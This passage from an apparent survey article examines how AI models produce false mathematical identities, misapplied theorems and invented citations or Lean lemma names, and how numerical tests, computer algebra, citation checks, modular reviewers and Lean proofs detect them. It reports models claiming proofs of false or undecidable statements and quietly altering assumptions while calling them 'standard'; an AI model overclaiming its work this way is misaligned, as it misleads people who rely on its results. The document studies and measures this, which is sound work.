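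The progress since BrokenMath is probably real, but differences in prompt wording may exaggerate it. BrokenMath tells the model to prove the statement, whereas BrokenArXiv asks it to "try to prove" it, which makes failure acceptable.

The prompt's wording alone doesn't explain this, though, since every model in the table got the same prompt. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 39.8% in October, which implies that at least 40% of its responses earned 0 or 1. Yet it scored between 82.5% and 87.7% on the companion test, far above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 45.7% to 64.9%. Kimi is weaker at mathematics but more often reports that it is stuck. Mathematical ability and the tendency to report failure are evidently separate, which supports the idea that training and incentives matter.

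A model can also claim to have a proof when the question can't be settled from the information given. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, including some of this kind. On those, the models claimed a nonexistent proof in 8.3%, 7.4% and 0.3% of cases in three sets of puzzles. The rates are low, but the puzzles are much simpler than research mathematics.

### Conditions that authors leave out

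Mathematicians often write "differentiating under the integral sign gives…" without stating the conditions for that step. They have checked the conditions, or they expect the reader to. A model trained on such text could learn to write the step whether or not the conditions hold.

This would explain misapplied theorems better than rarity does, because authors most often omit the conditions of the most familiar theorems. But none of the experiments above tests it. The closest evidence comes from BrokenArXiv, where models sometimes added an assumption to a false statement, or reinterpreted one of its terms, and claimed that this was "standard". A mathematician might mention a routine convention in the same way, but here the change altered what the model had to prove.

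Guo and colleagues asked three models for more rigour in 2025 and saw no clear improvement. This suggests that the omissions are not only a habit of style, because if they were, the request should have fixed many of them.

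## Can a computation catch a false identity?

A computation can often catch a false identity within seconds. Bailey refuted DeepSeek's "known formula" by evaluating both sides at a single value of $a$. Showing that an identity is true is harder, because a false formula can pass a numerical test, in extreme cases to billions of digits.

### Testing an identity with numbers

Landen's transformation, which GPT-5.4 Pro used to find its closed form for $I_0$, is a good identity to practise on. One version is

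$$K\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt k}{1+k}\right) = (1+k)\,K(k), \qquad 0\le k<1.$$

Suppose a model quotes it without the range. A careful test has six steps:

1. Fix the conventions and the domain. Here $K$ takes the modulus, so a program that expects $m=k^2$ needs the square of each argument.
2. Choose several ordinary values of $k$, such as 0.3, 0.47 and 0.81. The value $k=0$ is useless, because both sides are $\pi/2$ even if the factor $1+k$ is wrong.
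3. Evaluate the two sides by different methods.
4. Compare them. At $k=0.3$ both sides are 2.090463.
5. Repeat with more digits. The two sides of a true identity keep agreeing.
6. Test near the edges of the domain and just beyond them.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The AGM is the usual way to compute $K$, but using it for both sides here would compare a calculation with itself. The left side amounts to finding the AGM of $1+k$ and $1-k$. The average of those numbers is 1 and the square root of their product is $k'$, and these are the values from which the calculation for the right side starts. Integrating one side directly avoids the problem.

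Step 6 reveals the missing range. At $k=2$ the left side is 2.5286, but the right side is $2.5286\pm3.2348i$. The sign is ambiguous because $K$ has a branch cut for $k>1$, a line across which its value jumps. The real parts agree exactly, so a program that discards imaginary parts would report that the formula works at $k=2$.

One clear mismatch inside the domain refutes an identity. If the model had written $1+k^2$ instead of $1+k$, the right side at $k=0.3$ would be 1.7528, and no further test would be needed. A small difference, however, could be a rounding error. Ball arithmetic addresses this by attaching an error bound to every number. *Numerical Evaluation of Elliptic Functions, Elliptic Integrals and Modular Forms* (Johansson, 2018) describes software that does this for $K$, $E$ and related functions. If the two sides' error ranges don't overlap, the identity is false, assuming the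 software works correctly. If they overlap, the test is inconclusive.

### Testing a whole handbook

The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) is a large online handbook from the US standards institute NIST. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) translated its formulas into Mathematica and Maple and tested them automatically. They used ten general test values, four on the unit circle in the complex plane and six on the real line, chosen to avoid values that often cause problems, such as 0, $\pm1$ and $\pm i$. A formula passed only if its two sides differed by less than 0.001 for every permitted combination of values, up to a limit of 300 combinations.

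Mathematica simplified 1,235 of the 4,713 translated formulas to a true statement. Of the 3,474 that went on to numerical testing, 784 passed, 1,784 failed, and most of the rest ran out of time. The main causes of failure were branch cuts and conditions that the handbook states in the surrounding text, where the program couldn't find them, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the handbook's formula is wrong.

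The team checked this by running the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed, and 94 failed. In 79 of those cases Mathematica returned "indeterminate" or infinity, which suggests that the test had hit a point where the formula is undefined. Of the 14 distinct cases that remained, 12 failed because the program had missed a condition, and the other two revealed a bug in Mathematica. A person testing a model's formula can also miss a condition.

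Translation errors can also make a formula pass. In one case, the program treated an unspecified function $f$ as an ordinary variable, and the formula then passed both the symbolic and the numerical test. Still, an earlier version of the approach found two errors in the DLMF and a defect in Maple. Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues (2019) describe that version in *Semantic preserving bijective mappings for expressions involving special functions*.

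### High-precision fraud

Testing several points protects against a formula that happens to work at one special value. But some formulas contain no variable, so there is only one number to check on each side. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, give this example, in which both sums run over all integers:

$$\sum_n n^2e^{-n^2/2} = \sum_n e^{-n^2/2}.$$

The left side is 2.5066278 and the right side is 2.5066283. They differ by about $5\times10^{-7}$, so this false identity would pass at IntegralBench's tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

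Far better fakes exist. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, list twelve formulas for sums, of which five are true. The other seven are false but correct to at least 30 digits. One of the false ones is

$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty\frac{\lfloor n\tanh\pi\rfloor}{10^n} = \frac1{81},$$

where $\lfloor x\rfloor$ means $x$ rounded down to a whole number. It is correct to 267 digits.

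Cook (2021) explains why in *Close but no cigar*. The number $\tanh\pi$ is about 0.99627, so $n\tanh\pi$ is slightly less than $n$ and rounds down to $n-1$. If it rounded down to $n-1$ for every $n$, the sum would be exactly $1/81$. But the gap between $n$ and $n\tanh\pi$ grows by about 0.00373 with each term and passes 1 at $n=269$, so the 269th term is $267/10^{269}$ instead of $268/10^{269}$.

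The most extreme of Borwein and Borwein's false formulas is correct to at least 42 billion digits. Bradshaw and Vignat write it as

$$\frac1{10^5}\sum_n e^{-n^2/10^{10}} = \sqrt\pi.$$

Replacing $10^5$ with a general number $a$ shows where the digits come from. The sum approximates the area under the curve $e^{-x^2}$, which is $\sqrt\pi$, using strips of width $1/a$. To a very good approximation,

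$$\frac1a\sum_n e^{-n^2/a^2} \approx \sqrt\pi\left(1+2e^{-\pi^2a^2}\right).$$

At $a=1$ the sum is 1.77264 and $\sqrt\pi$ is 1.77245. At $a=2$ the two values agree to about 17 digits, more than ordinary computer arithmetic keeps. The number of correct digits grows roughly as $4.3a^2$, reaching 43 billion at $a=10^5$.

Raising the precision would never reveal in practice that this formula is false, but changing its constants does so immediately. With $a=1$, the two sides differ in the fourth decimal place. If you replace $\tanh\pi$ with $\tanh1$ in the other sum, the pattern breaks at the fifth term. When a formula contains a suspiciously specific constant, it helps to replace the constant with a variable and test other values.

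Borwein and Borwein chose their examples to deceive, and a formula that a model makes up will rarely be as close to correct. DeepSeek's formula, for example, was wrong by a factor of 12.

### Checks that prove something

Some calculations do prove an identity. If you differentiate a proposed antiderivative and get the original function back, it is correct on any interval where both are defined and the derivative exists throughout. Take

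$$\int k\,K(k)\,dk = E(k)-(1-k^2)K(k)+C.$$

The check needs two derivatives:

$$\frac{dE}{dk} = \frac{E-K}{k}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dk} = \frac{E-k'^2K}{k\,k'^2}.$$

The first comes from differentiating inside the integral that defines $E$, and the second takes an extra step. With $k'^2=1-k^2$, the derivative of the right side is

$$\frac{E-K}{k}+2kK-\frac{E-k'^2K}{k} = 2kK-\frac{(1-k'^2)K}{k} = 2kK-kK = kK.$$

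This holds for every $k$ between 0 and 1, so it settles the matter in a way that no list of test values could.

The check doesn't protect against misusing the antiderivative afterwards. For example,

$$F(x) = \frac2{\sqrt3}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt3}\right)$$

has the derivative $1/(2+\cos x)$ wherever $F$ is defined. Since $F(0)=F(2\pi)=0$, subtracting the endpoint values suggests that the integral from 0 to $2\pi$ is 0. The true value is $2\pi/\sqrt3\approx3.628$, because $F$ jumps at $x=\pi$.

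The second method is to show that both sides satisfy the same differential equation and start from the same values. If the equation is one that has only one solution with those starting values, the two sides must be equal. This turns the numerical evidence for Legendre's relation into a proof. Let

$$L(k) = EK'+E'K-KK'.$$

The derivatives of $K'$ and $E'$ follow from those of $K$ and $E$ by the chain rule, since $dk'/dk=-k/k'$. After multiplying $dL/dk$ by $k\,k'^2$, we can collect the coefficient of each product:

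| Product | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| $EK'$ | $k'^2+k^2-1=0$ |
| $E'K$ | $1-k^2-k'^2=0$ |
| $KK'$ | $-k'^2+k^2+k'^2-k^2=0$ |
| $EE'$ | $-1+1=0$ |

So $dL/dk=0$, and $L$ has the same value for every $k$ between 0 and 1. Substituting the closed forms for $K$ and $E$ at $k=1/\sqrt2$ gives exactly $L=\pi/2$.

The equation here is first-order, so one starting value is enough, but a second-order equation usually needs two. For example, $\sin x$ and $2\sin x$ both satisfy $y''=-y$ and equal 0 at $x=0$, but their slopes there differ.

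The equation must also hold across the whole interval. In Clausen's formula, the two sides satisfy the same equation only up to $k=1/\sqrt2$. The series side has a corner at that point and then decreases, while $K^2$ keeps rising smoothly.

### Systems that check their own steps

An early system, *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024), ruled out invented formulas by not letting the model write any formulas into the solution. A small model with 10 million parameters was trained to choose the next step in an integration by picking part of the expression, a rule from a fixed list, and any settings the rule needs, such as a substitution. A separate program then carries out the step or rejects it, so the model can choose an unhelpful rule but can't get a rule's formula wrong. For example, if the model proposes $y=\ln x$, the program turns $\int x(4x+\ln x-2)\,dx$ into $\int(y+4e^y-2)e^{2y}\,dy$.

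AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% of 10,000 test integrals, compared with 83.3% for the SymPy module that generated its training examples. GPT-4o-mini got 65.5% of a sample of 1,000 right, judged by final answers alone. But AlphaIntegrator handles only indefinite integrals that its rules can solve, and its guarantee depends on those rules being correct. A substitution such as $y=\ln x$ also requires $x$ to be positive.

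Belyy and colleagues let the model write freely and check the result afterwards, in a loop they call generate, verify, refine. A CAS differentiates a proposed antiderivative and tries to simplify the difference from the original function to zero. If that is inconclusive, it compares numerical values. When an answer fails, the model tries again with feedback. If it still fails, the model suggests a transformation of the integral, the CAS checks that the new form is equivalent, and the model tries to solve the new form.

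In one example, a model gave $\frac14x^4\sin(x^4)$ as the antiderivative of $x^7\cos(x^4)$. Its derivative is $x^7\cos(x^4)+x^3\sin(x^4)$, which has an unwanted second term. After feedback, the model added $\frac14\cos(x^4)$, whose derivative cancels that term.

Another example needed a transformation:

$$I = \int_0^2\frac{dx}{\sqrt x\,\big(1+\sqrt{x(2-x)}\big)^{3/2}}.$$

Feedback alone didn't fix the model's wrong answer, but the substitution $x=2\sin^2\theta$ did. It gives

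$$I = 2\sqrt2\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{\cos\theta}{(\sin\theta+\cos\theta)^3}\,d\theta.$$

Replacing $\theta$ with $\pi/2-\theta$ swaps the sine and cosine, so the average of the two versions has numerator $\frac12(\sin\theta+\cos\theta)$. The integral simplifies to $\sqrt2\int_0^{\pi/2}(\sin\theta+\cos\theta)^{-2}\,d\theta$, which equals $\sqrt2$.

The conference proceedings that Buchberger, Charton and colleagues (2026) edited, *SCML-2026*, contain the team's failure rates on 400 hard integrals. The figures are accurate to about one percentage point:

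| Model | First attempt | After feedback | After transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60% | 50% | 46% |

The loop helped every model, but switching to a better model helped much more. Gemini 3 failed less often on its first attempt than any of the others did after the full process. Some of the gain from feedback probably comes from having another try, and the paper doesn't report a comparison without feedback. But the CAS still identifies the answers that need another try.

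The team's larger set of about 1,500 integrals also draws on books of difficult integrals and the MIT Integration Bee. Feedback and transformations both helped even the newer models tested on this set solve some additional integrals, though transformations helped weaker models most.

Checking also raises the estimated cost for 100 integrals, from $1.74 for a single attempt by DeepSeek V4 to $10.79 for the full loop. That is still far less than the $56.30 for single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro.

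A model can even do worse with a checking system than without one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested an agent that split each problem into parts, solved them, checked the parts with SymPy and combined the results. On 20 problems it scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone scored 20 every time. The agent did worse mainly because of how the model split up the problems. In Belyy and colleagues' loop, by contrast, the model first attempts the whole problem, so a correct answer that passes the check needs no further work. ASyMOB found that compulsory Python use did not help strong models, which also suggests that checks work better after the model has attempted the problem freely.

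### Computer algebra systems make mistakes too

All of this assumes that the CAS is right. *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013) describes how Mathematica gave completely wrong results in exact calculations. The researchers used only polynomials and whole numbers, some with about 10,000 digits, so rounding could not be the cause. They point out that users of commercial systems can't inspect the code to find out what went wrong.

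A more common danger is a correct answer that loses its condition. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found an example with an integral that equals the Bessel function $J_0(z)$ for every complex $z$. Mathematica evaluated it as $J_0(|z|)$, with the condition that $z$ is real. That is correct, because $J_0(-z)=J_0(z)$. But a command that removes the condition from the output leaves only $J_0(|z|)$, which at $z=i$ gives $J_0(1)\approx0.765$ instead of the true value, $J_0(i)\approx1.266$.

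More often, a CAS fails to find an answer. In *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*, Abbasi (2024) ran nine systems on 3,809 integrals. Mathematica solved 99.6% and SymPy 69.8%. However, the tests checked only the answers from Mathematica, Maple and Rubi, a rule-based package. The scores for the other six systems, including SymPy, assume that every antiderivative was correct, so they don't measure how often those systems make mistakes.

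Using two systems with separate code is a sensible precaution, and the differentiation check also helps. Finding an antiderivative can take a long and complicated search, but differentiating one takes only a few simple rules, so a bug in the search is unlikely to produce a wrong answer that passes the check.

### What numerical tests miss

Some claims have no number to test. A proof may need to know that a differential equation has a solution, or that a random system has at most one equilibrium. Convergence is also difficult to judge from a calculation. The sum

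$$\sum_{n=2}^\infty\frac1{n\ln n}$$

is about 3.42 after a million terms and 3.83 after a billion. It looks as if it might be settling down, but it grows without limit. A program that stops at any fixed number of terms will return a perfectly reasonable value.

Testing only the final answer also misses errors that cancel. Gemini 3 Pro's derivation of Bailey's Problem 1 contained false lines but ended with the correct formula. Testing every line would have caught the errors.

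Testing every formula in a derivation numerically doesn't always reveal a gap in the proof. If someone skips the delicate last step in Conrad's calculation of $\int_0^\infty\frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx$, the proof is incomplete, but every formula in it still passes a numerical test.

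## Can citation checks, reviewers or proof assistants catch a misapplied theorem?

Looking up a theorem and checking whether its conditions hold where it is used will expose most misapplications. Models can now do much of this work, but they still miss many errors. A proof assistant rejects a proof that misapplies a theorem, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

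### Looking up the source

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which AI agents plan, write and check proofs of research problems. The system includes a citation check because, without one, a "high percentage" of the citations from Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty. The paper doesn't give the exact percentage. The errors include made-up theorems, wrong attributions, dead links, and real sources that don't contain the claim, so even an exact figure would not show how often the models invent theorems.

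For every borrowed result, QED's prover has to write out the exact statement, give the title, authors and location of the source, and explain why all the conditions hold. A separate agent, which sees the finished proof but not the prover's working, then checks five things:

1. The link works.
2. The title and authors match.
3. The source contains the statement at the given location.
4. The proof quotes the statement word for word.
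5. The conditions hold in this case, and the proof applies the result correctly.

Here is how the checks would deal with some of the errors discussed earlier:

| What the derivation cites | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $KK'=\pi^2/4$, from a paper that does not exist | Fails check 1 or 2 |
| $KK'=\pi^2/4$, from entry 8.129.1 of Gradshteyn and Ryzhik | Fails check 3 |
| Clausen's formula, quoted without its range | Fails check 4 |
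| Clausen's formula, quoted with its range but used at $k=\sqrt3/2$ | Fails check 5 |
| Cauchy's value for a divergent integral, from Gradshteyn and Ryzhik | Passes all five |

The first two checks are the easiest to automate, but they would have missed the error when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real paper by Guth for a theorem that isn't in it. The method as a whole can't catch the error in the last row, because the false formula is in the table of integrals. Finding that error takes a computation or a proof.

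An unsupported claim has no citation to look up, so QED's prover must tag each nontrivial step of its own and write it out in full. The verifier flags any nontrivial step without a tag. Unlike the phrase-based detector described earlier, this check doesn't depend on the model using a word such as "standard".

An and colleagues tested the citation rules separately on only two problems, both in probability. Without the required format, the prover sometimes misstated a theorem so badly that its use was invalid. Without the independent check, one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes, so readers could not have verified it, though it may well be true.

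With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the full QED system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. But with so few cases, the true share of bad proofs among those QED accepts could be as high as 16% (the upper end of a 95% interval), even if the cases were independent. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, or how much of the success came from checking citations.

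### A reviewer that takes one condition at a time

A reviewer can lose track of a condition in a long proof. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to prevent this by splitting the proof up. (This is Luke Bailey, not the David Bailey who tested models on Euler sums.)

In this method, a model first rewrites the proof in ordinary mathematical English as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules one at a time, assuming that any other module they rely on is correct. Finally, it checks the errors it found against the original proof, because the rewriting may have introduced some of them.

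One example is an AI-written solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem about a set $S$ of numbers. An early step shows that $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in $S$ have the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof placed the earlier result right beside the lemma that misused it, and the reviewer caught the error.

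For research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues add a strict rule about outside results. The reviewer must find the exact statement of the result in a credible source, including all its hypotheses, and check whether each one holds in the proof. It must also confirm that the proof doesn't use a stronger conclusion than the source gives. If it can't confirm a hypothesis, it must report an error.

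The rule would disallow the earlier attempt to differentiate $\int_0^\infty \sin(ax)/x\,dx$ inside the integral. A reviewer who checked only that the functions are continuous and the original integral converges would approve the step, even though the differentiated integral fails the last condition.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which the human referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 was the reviewer in both rows below, and the figures are for a single run:

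| Method | Known errors found | Reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 checks the rewritten proof module by module | 66% | 77% |

The difference is about three errors, 16 instead of 13. Both reviewers had the rule about outside results, so the comparison measures the benefit of splitting up the proof, not how much the rule helped. Repeated runs raised the modular reviewer's share to 71% but barely changed the other's.

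The test set also leaves out the hardest cases to judge, because the team kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. The whole-proof reviewer may have had an unintended hint, too. Its instructions give, as an example of an error, a cited result that holds for almost every $x$ when the proof needs every $x$, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made almost exactly this mistake on Problem 5 of the same batch.

Approval from such a reviewer is useful but far from conclusive. If it finds 66% of errors, it will miss the error in a proof that has only one about a third of the time. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, did worse on published research. Barkallah and colleagues gave it 100 papers whose authors later corrected a mistake, and even after eight runs it missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method.

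### Why Lean rejects an invented lemma

Lean treats a theorem as a kind of function. The inputs are mathematical objects and proofs of the hypotheses, and the output is a proof of the conclusion.

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, a benchmark of 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, print a short example by DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. The task is to show that if $f$ is differentiable and repeats every $2\pi$, then $f'$ is zero somewhere between 0 and $2\pi$. The main step of the model's proof is

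`exists_deriv_eq_slope f hlt hcont hdiff_on`

Lean handles this line in four steps:

1. It looks for the name `exists_deriv_eq_slope` among the definitions and theorems available to the file. This is Mathlib's name for the mean value theorem.
2. It finds out which inputs the theorem needs. Here they are a function and proofs of three facts: that $0<2\pi$, that $f$ is continuous from 0 to $2\pi$, and that $f$ is differentiable between those points.
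3. It compares each input with what the theorem requires. The names `hlt`, `hcont` and `hdiff_on` refer to proofs of the three facts, which the model gave in earlier lines.
4. If everything matches, the proof can use the conclusion, which is that $f'(c) = (f(2\pi)-f(0))/2\pi$ for some $c$ between 0 and $2\pi$.

Since $f(2\pi)=f(0)$, the slope is zero and the proof is nearly finished.

A made-up lemma name fails at step 1, even if it looks plausible. A missing hypothesis fails at step 3. If the model leaves out `hcont`, for example, Lean reports an error because a proof of differentiability is in the place of a proof of continuity. The model can't avoid the error by writing that continuity is "clear".

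The bad differentiation of $\int_0^\infty\sin(ax)/x\,dx$ would also fail at step 3. Mathlib's theorem requires a function $g(x)$ with a finite integral, such that $|\cos(ax)|\le g(x)$ for all $a$ near the value of interest. No such function exists. Once $x$ is large, a tiny change in $a$ can make $|\cos(ax)|$ reach 1, so $g(x)$ would have to be at least 1 from there on, and its integral would be infinite.

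A model could instead state $KK'=\pi^2/4$ as a new lemma, but then it would have to prove it. Lean does let users write `sorry` in place of a proof, which triggers a warning, or declare any statement to be an axiom. Software can easily detect both, and Pu and colleagues count a proof as successful only if it has no `sorry` and leaves the original theorem unchanged.

Lean doesn't check citations. A comment could credit a lemma to a paper that doesn't exist, and the proof would still be valid because no step depends on the comment.

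### Made-up names in Mathlib

Models often fail at step 1. In an example from Pu and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B had to show that $\log|x|$ is harmonic on the plane without the origin. It wrote `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOn`, which is not in Mathlib, although the problem contained the correct name, `InnerProductSpace.HarmonicOnNhd`.

*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBER, a benchmark of applied mathematics. Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's attempts, and 1,512 (47%) concerned theorems or definitions that don't exist. About a third came from misusing Lean's commands or real theorems. That group includes failures to prove a theorem's conditions, but Yang and colleagues don't count these separately.

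One proof can produce several error messages, and a made-up name can stand for a true fact, so the 47% figure isn't the share of proofs that contained invented mathematics. For example, one made-up name in AMBER, `convexHull_eq_sInter`, suggests that the smallest convex set containing a given set is the intersection of all the convex sets that contain it. This is true, and Mathlib has it under a slightly different name.

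Pu and colleagues also found that made-up names and unfinished proofs were the two main causes of failure. Their published counts seem to combine the two, and they also counted a real theorem's name as made up if the model left out part of it, so MA-ProofBench doesn't provide a reliable rate of invented names.

Lean is so strict that a model can prove a theorem in ordinary prose and still fail to prove it in Lean. GLM-5.1 wrote prose proofs of the 100 undergraduate problems in MA-ProofBench, and GPT-5.5 graded 90 of them as fully correct. In Lean, GLM-5.1 solved only one of the problems, with 32 attempts at each. GPT-5.5 had the best Lean score of the models tested, solving 16% of the undergraduate problems within eight attempts.

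These scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do in Lean, because the models wrote each proof in one pass. An agent that can run Lean can read the error message, search Mathlib for the right name and try again.

### When the formal statement means something else

A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the author had in mind. Calculus is especially prone to this mismatch because division, square roots and integrals in Mathlib must have a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the expression undefined. By convention, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does integrating a function that isn't absolutely integrable.

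As a result, the false conclusion from the bad differentiation,

$$\int_0^\infty \cos(ax)\,dx = 0,$$

is a theorem in Mathlib if you write it in the most obvious way. The true formula

$$\int_0^\infty\frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx=\frac\pi2$$

is false if you write it the same way. This integral converges only through cancellation, so Mathlib's standard integral gives it the value 0. To express the usual meaning, you have to integrate up to a cutoff $T$ and take the limit as $T$ grows. Lean doesn't warn you about any of this, since every step is valid under its definitions.

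A formal statement can also have hypotheses that contradict each other. From $x>2$ and $x<1$ you can prove that $x=7$, or anything else. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a much less obvious case while translating a result about the Fresnel integral

$$C(z)=\int_0^z\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t^2}{2}\right)dt.$$

The result describes the zeros of $C$ whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The handbook lists them by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed all of them by increasing real part, which is impossible. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, $x+iy$ and $y+ix$. By the handbook's approximation, one pair is close to $19.975+0.066i$ and $0.066+19.975i$. In pairs further out, the smaller of $x$ and $y$ shrinks towards zero, so no zero has the smallest real part and the list has no first entry.

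The Lean proof was valid, but only because its hypotheses were impossible to satisfy. Every AI judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the translation as faithful. Ordering the zeros by absolute value instead of real part would not alone have fixed the translation, because the two zeros in a pair have the same absolute value and can't both belong to a strictly increasing list.

A vacuity check can catch a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the same proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

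Problems in ordinary English can have a similar flaw. In one of its five successful projects, QED solved the problem as written, and the experts then realised their conditions were too weak and allowed a degenerate answer. They strengthened the conditions, and QED solved the new version too.

### A Lean version of the NIST handbook

The Fresnel example comes from the Formalized Library of Mathematical Functions (FLMF), a partial translation of NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean by Mei and Douglas, of Harvard and the company AletheAI. It is not an official NIST edition, but the committee that runs the Digital Library has given them feedback.

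AI agents write the Lean statements and proofs. The statements then go through three kinds of check:

- One model compares the Lean statement directly with the handbook. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments, and a judge compares the result with the original.
- A program evaluates both sides of the formula at sample points, where this is possible.
- The vacuity check looks for proofs that don't depend on the conclusion.

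Mei and Douglas tested this on 471 statements, 289 of them wrong. The combined checks let through 5 of the wrong statements, compared with 28 for GPT-5.5 alone. But they also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5, which left more false alarms for people or other agents to sort out. The comparison favours the combined checks because the numerical or vacuity check had originally found the errors in 76 of the wrong statements. The comparison is probably fairer on a separate set of undergraduate problems, where the combined checks let through 14 of 204 wrong statements and GPT-5.5 let through 26.

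Like any test at sample points, the numerical check can miss errors at points it doesn't test. If the Lean statement covers a smaller domain than the handbook does, the formula will pass at every point in that domain.

This is how much of the handbook FLMF covers:

| Chapter | Equations | Stated in Lean | Proved | Statement verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error functions and Fresnel integrals | 137 | 137 | 137 | 136 |
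| Gamma function | 164 | 162 | 137 | 123 |
| Hypergeometric function ${}_2F_1$ | 202 | 198 | 157 | 52 |
| Zeta and related functions | 174 | 24 | 23 | 10 |
| Bessel functions | 698 | 52 | 40 | 10 |
| Elliptic integrals | 464 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| All 36 chapters | 8,833 | 1,326 | 1,142 | 641 |

Overall, 15% of the equations have a Lean statement and 13% have a proof. More equations have proofs than verified statements, so at least 501 proved statements have not passed the checks for whether they match the handbook. Lean guarantees that these statements are true as written, but they may not be the formulas in the handbook.

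Coverage is very uneven. Someone checking a derivation about the error function can use FLMF for almost everything in that chapter, but for $K$ and $E$ they would probably have to prove most of the standard identities first. Mathlib and other Lean projects may contain some special-function results that FLMF doesn't, but there seems to be no complete count across them. The gaps may not last long, because Mei and Douglas produced about 1,000 entries in two person-months.

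The agents' translation revealed misprints in three of the handbook's equations about theta functions, and the committee confirmed and corrected them. In equation 20.13.5, the handbook gave a sum as the function $\theta_4$ when it should have been $\theta_2$. At one test point the sum is 1.5982, which matches $\theta_2$, but the printed formula gives 0.3972.

### Strict checking of unreliable proofs

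A checker's mistakes matter more when correct proofs are rare. Suppose one attempt in 100 is correct, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the reviewer would accept 10 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones, so about five out of six accepted proofs would be wrong. If the attempts were written in Lean, Lean would accept only the 10 correct ones.

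A system that makes many mistakes can still produce a reliable result if Lean checks its proofs. The Riemann hypothesis proof has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to check by hand, and the AI very likely tried lemmas that didn't exist or didn't apply while writing them. Lean would not accept a finished proof that contained any of those failed steps.

People do have to read the statement, but it is short. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is even shorter. The hypothesis is that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at $-2,-4,-6,\dots$, then the real part of $s$ is $\frac12$. Mathlib's version excludes $s=1$ because the zeta function is infinite there, but Mathlib has to give it some value.

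The retractions from OpenAI's October release are only weak evidence that Lean helps. All three retracted papers lacked Lean code, but so did more than half of the papers in the release, so this would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

A closed form containing $K$ and $E$ is also short enough for a person to check. They would need to confirm which integral the formal statement describes, for which values of $k$ it holds, and whether the Lean definition of $K$ takes $k$ or $k^2$ as its argument.
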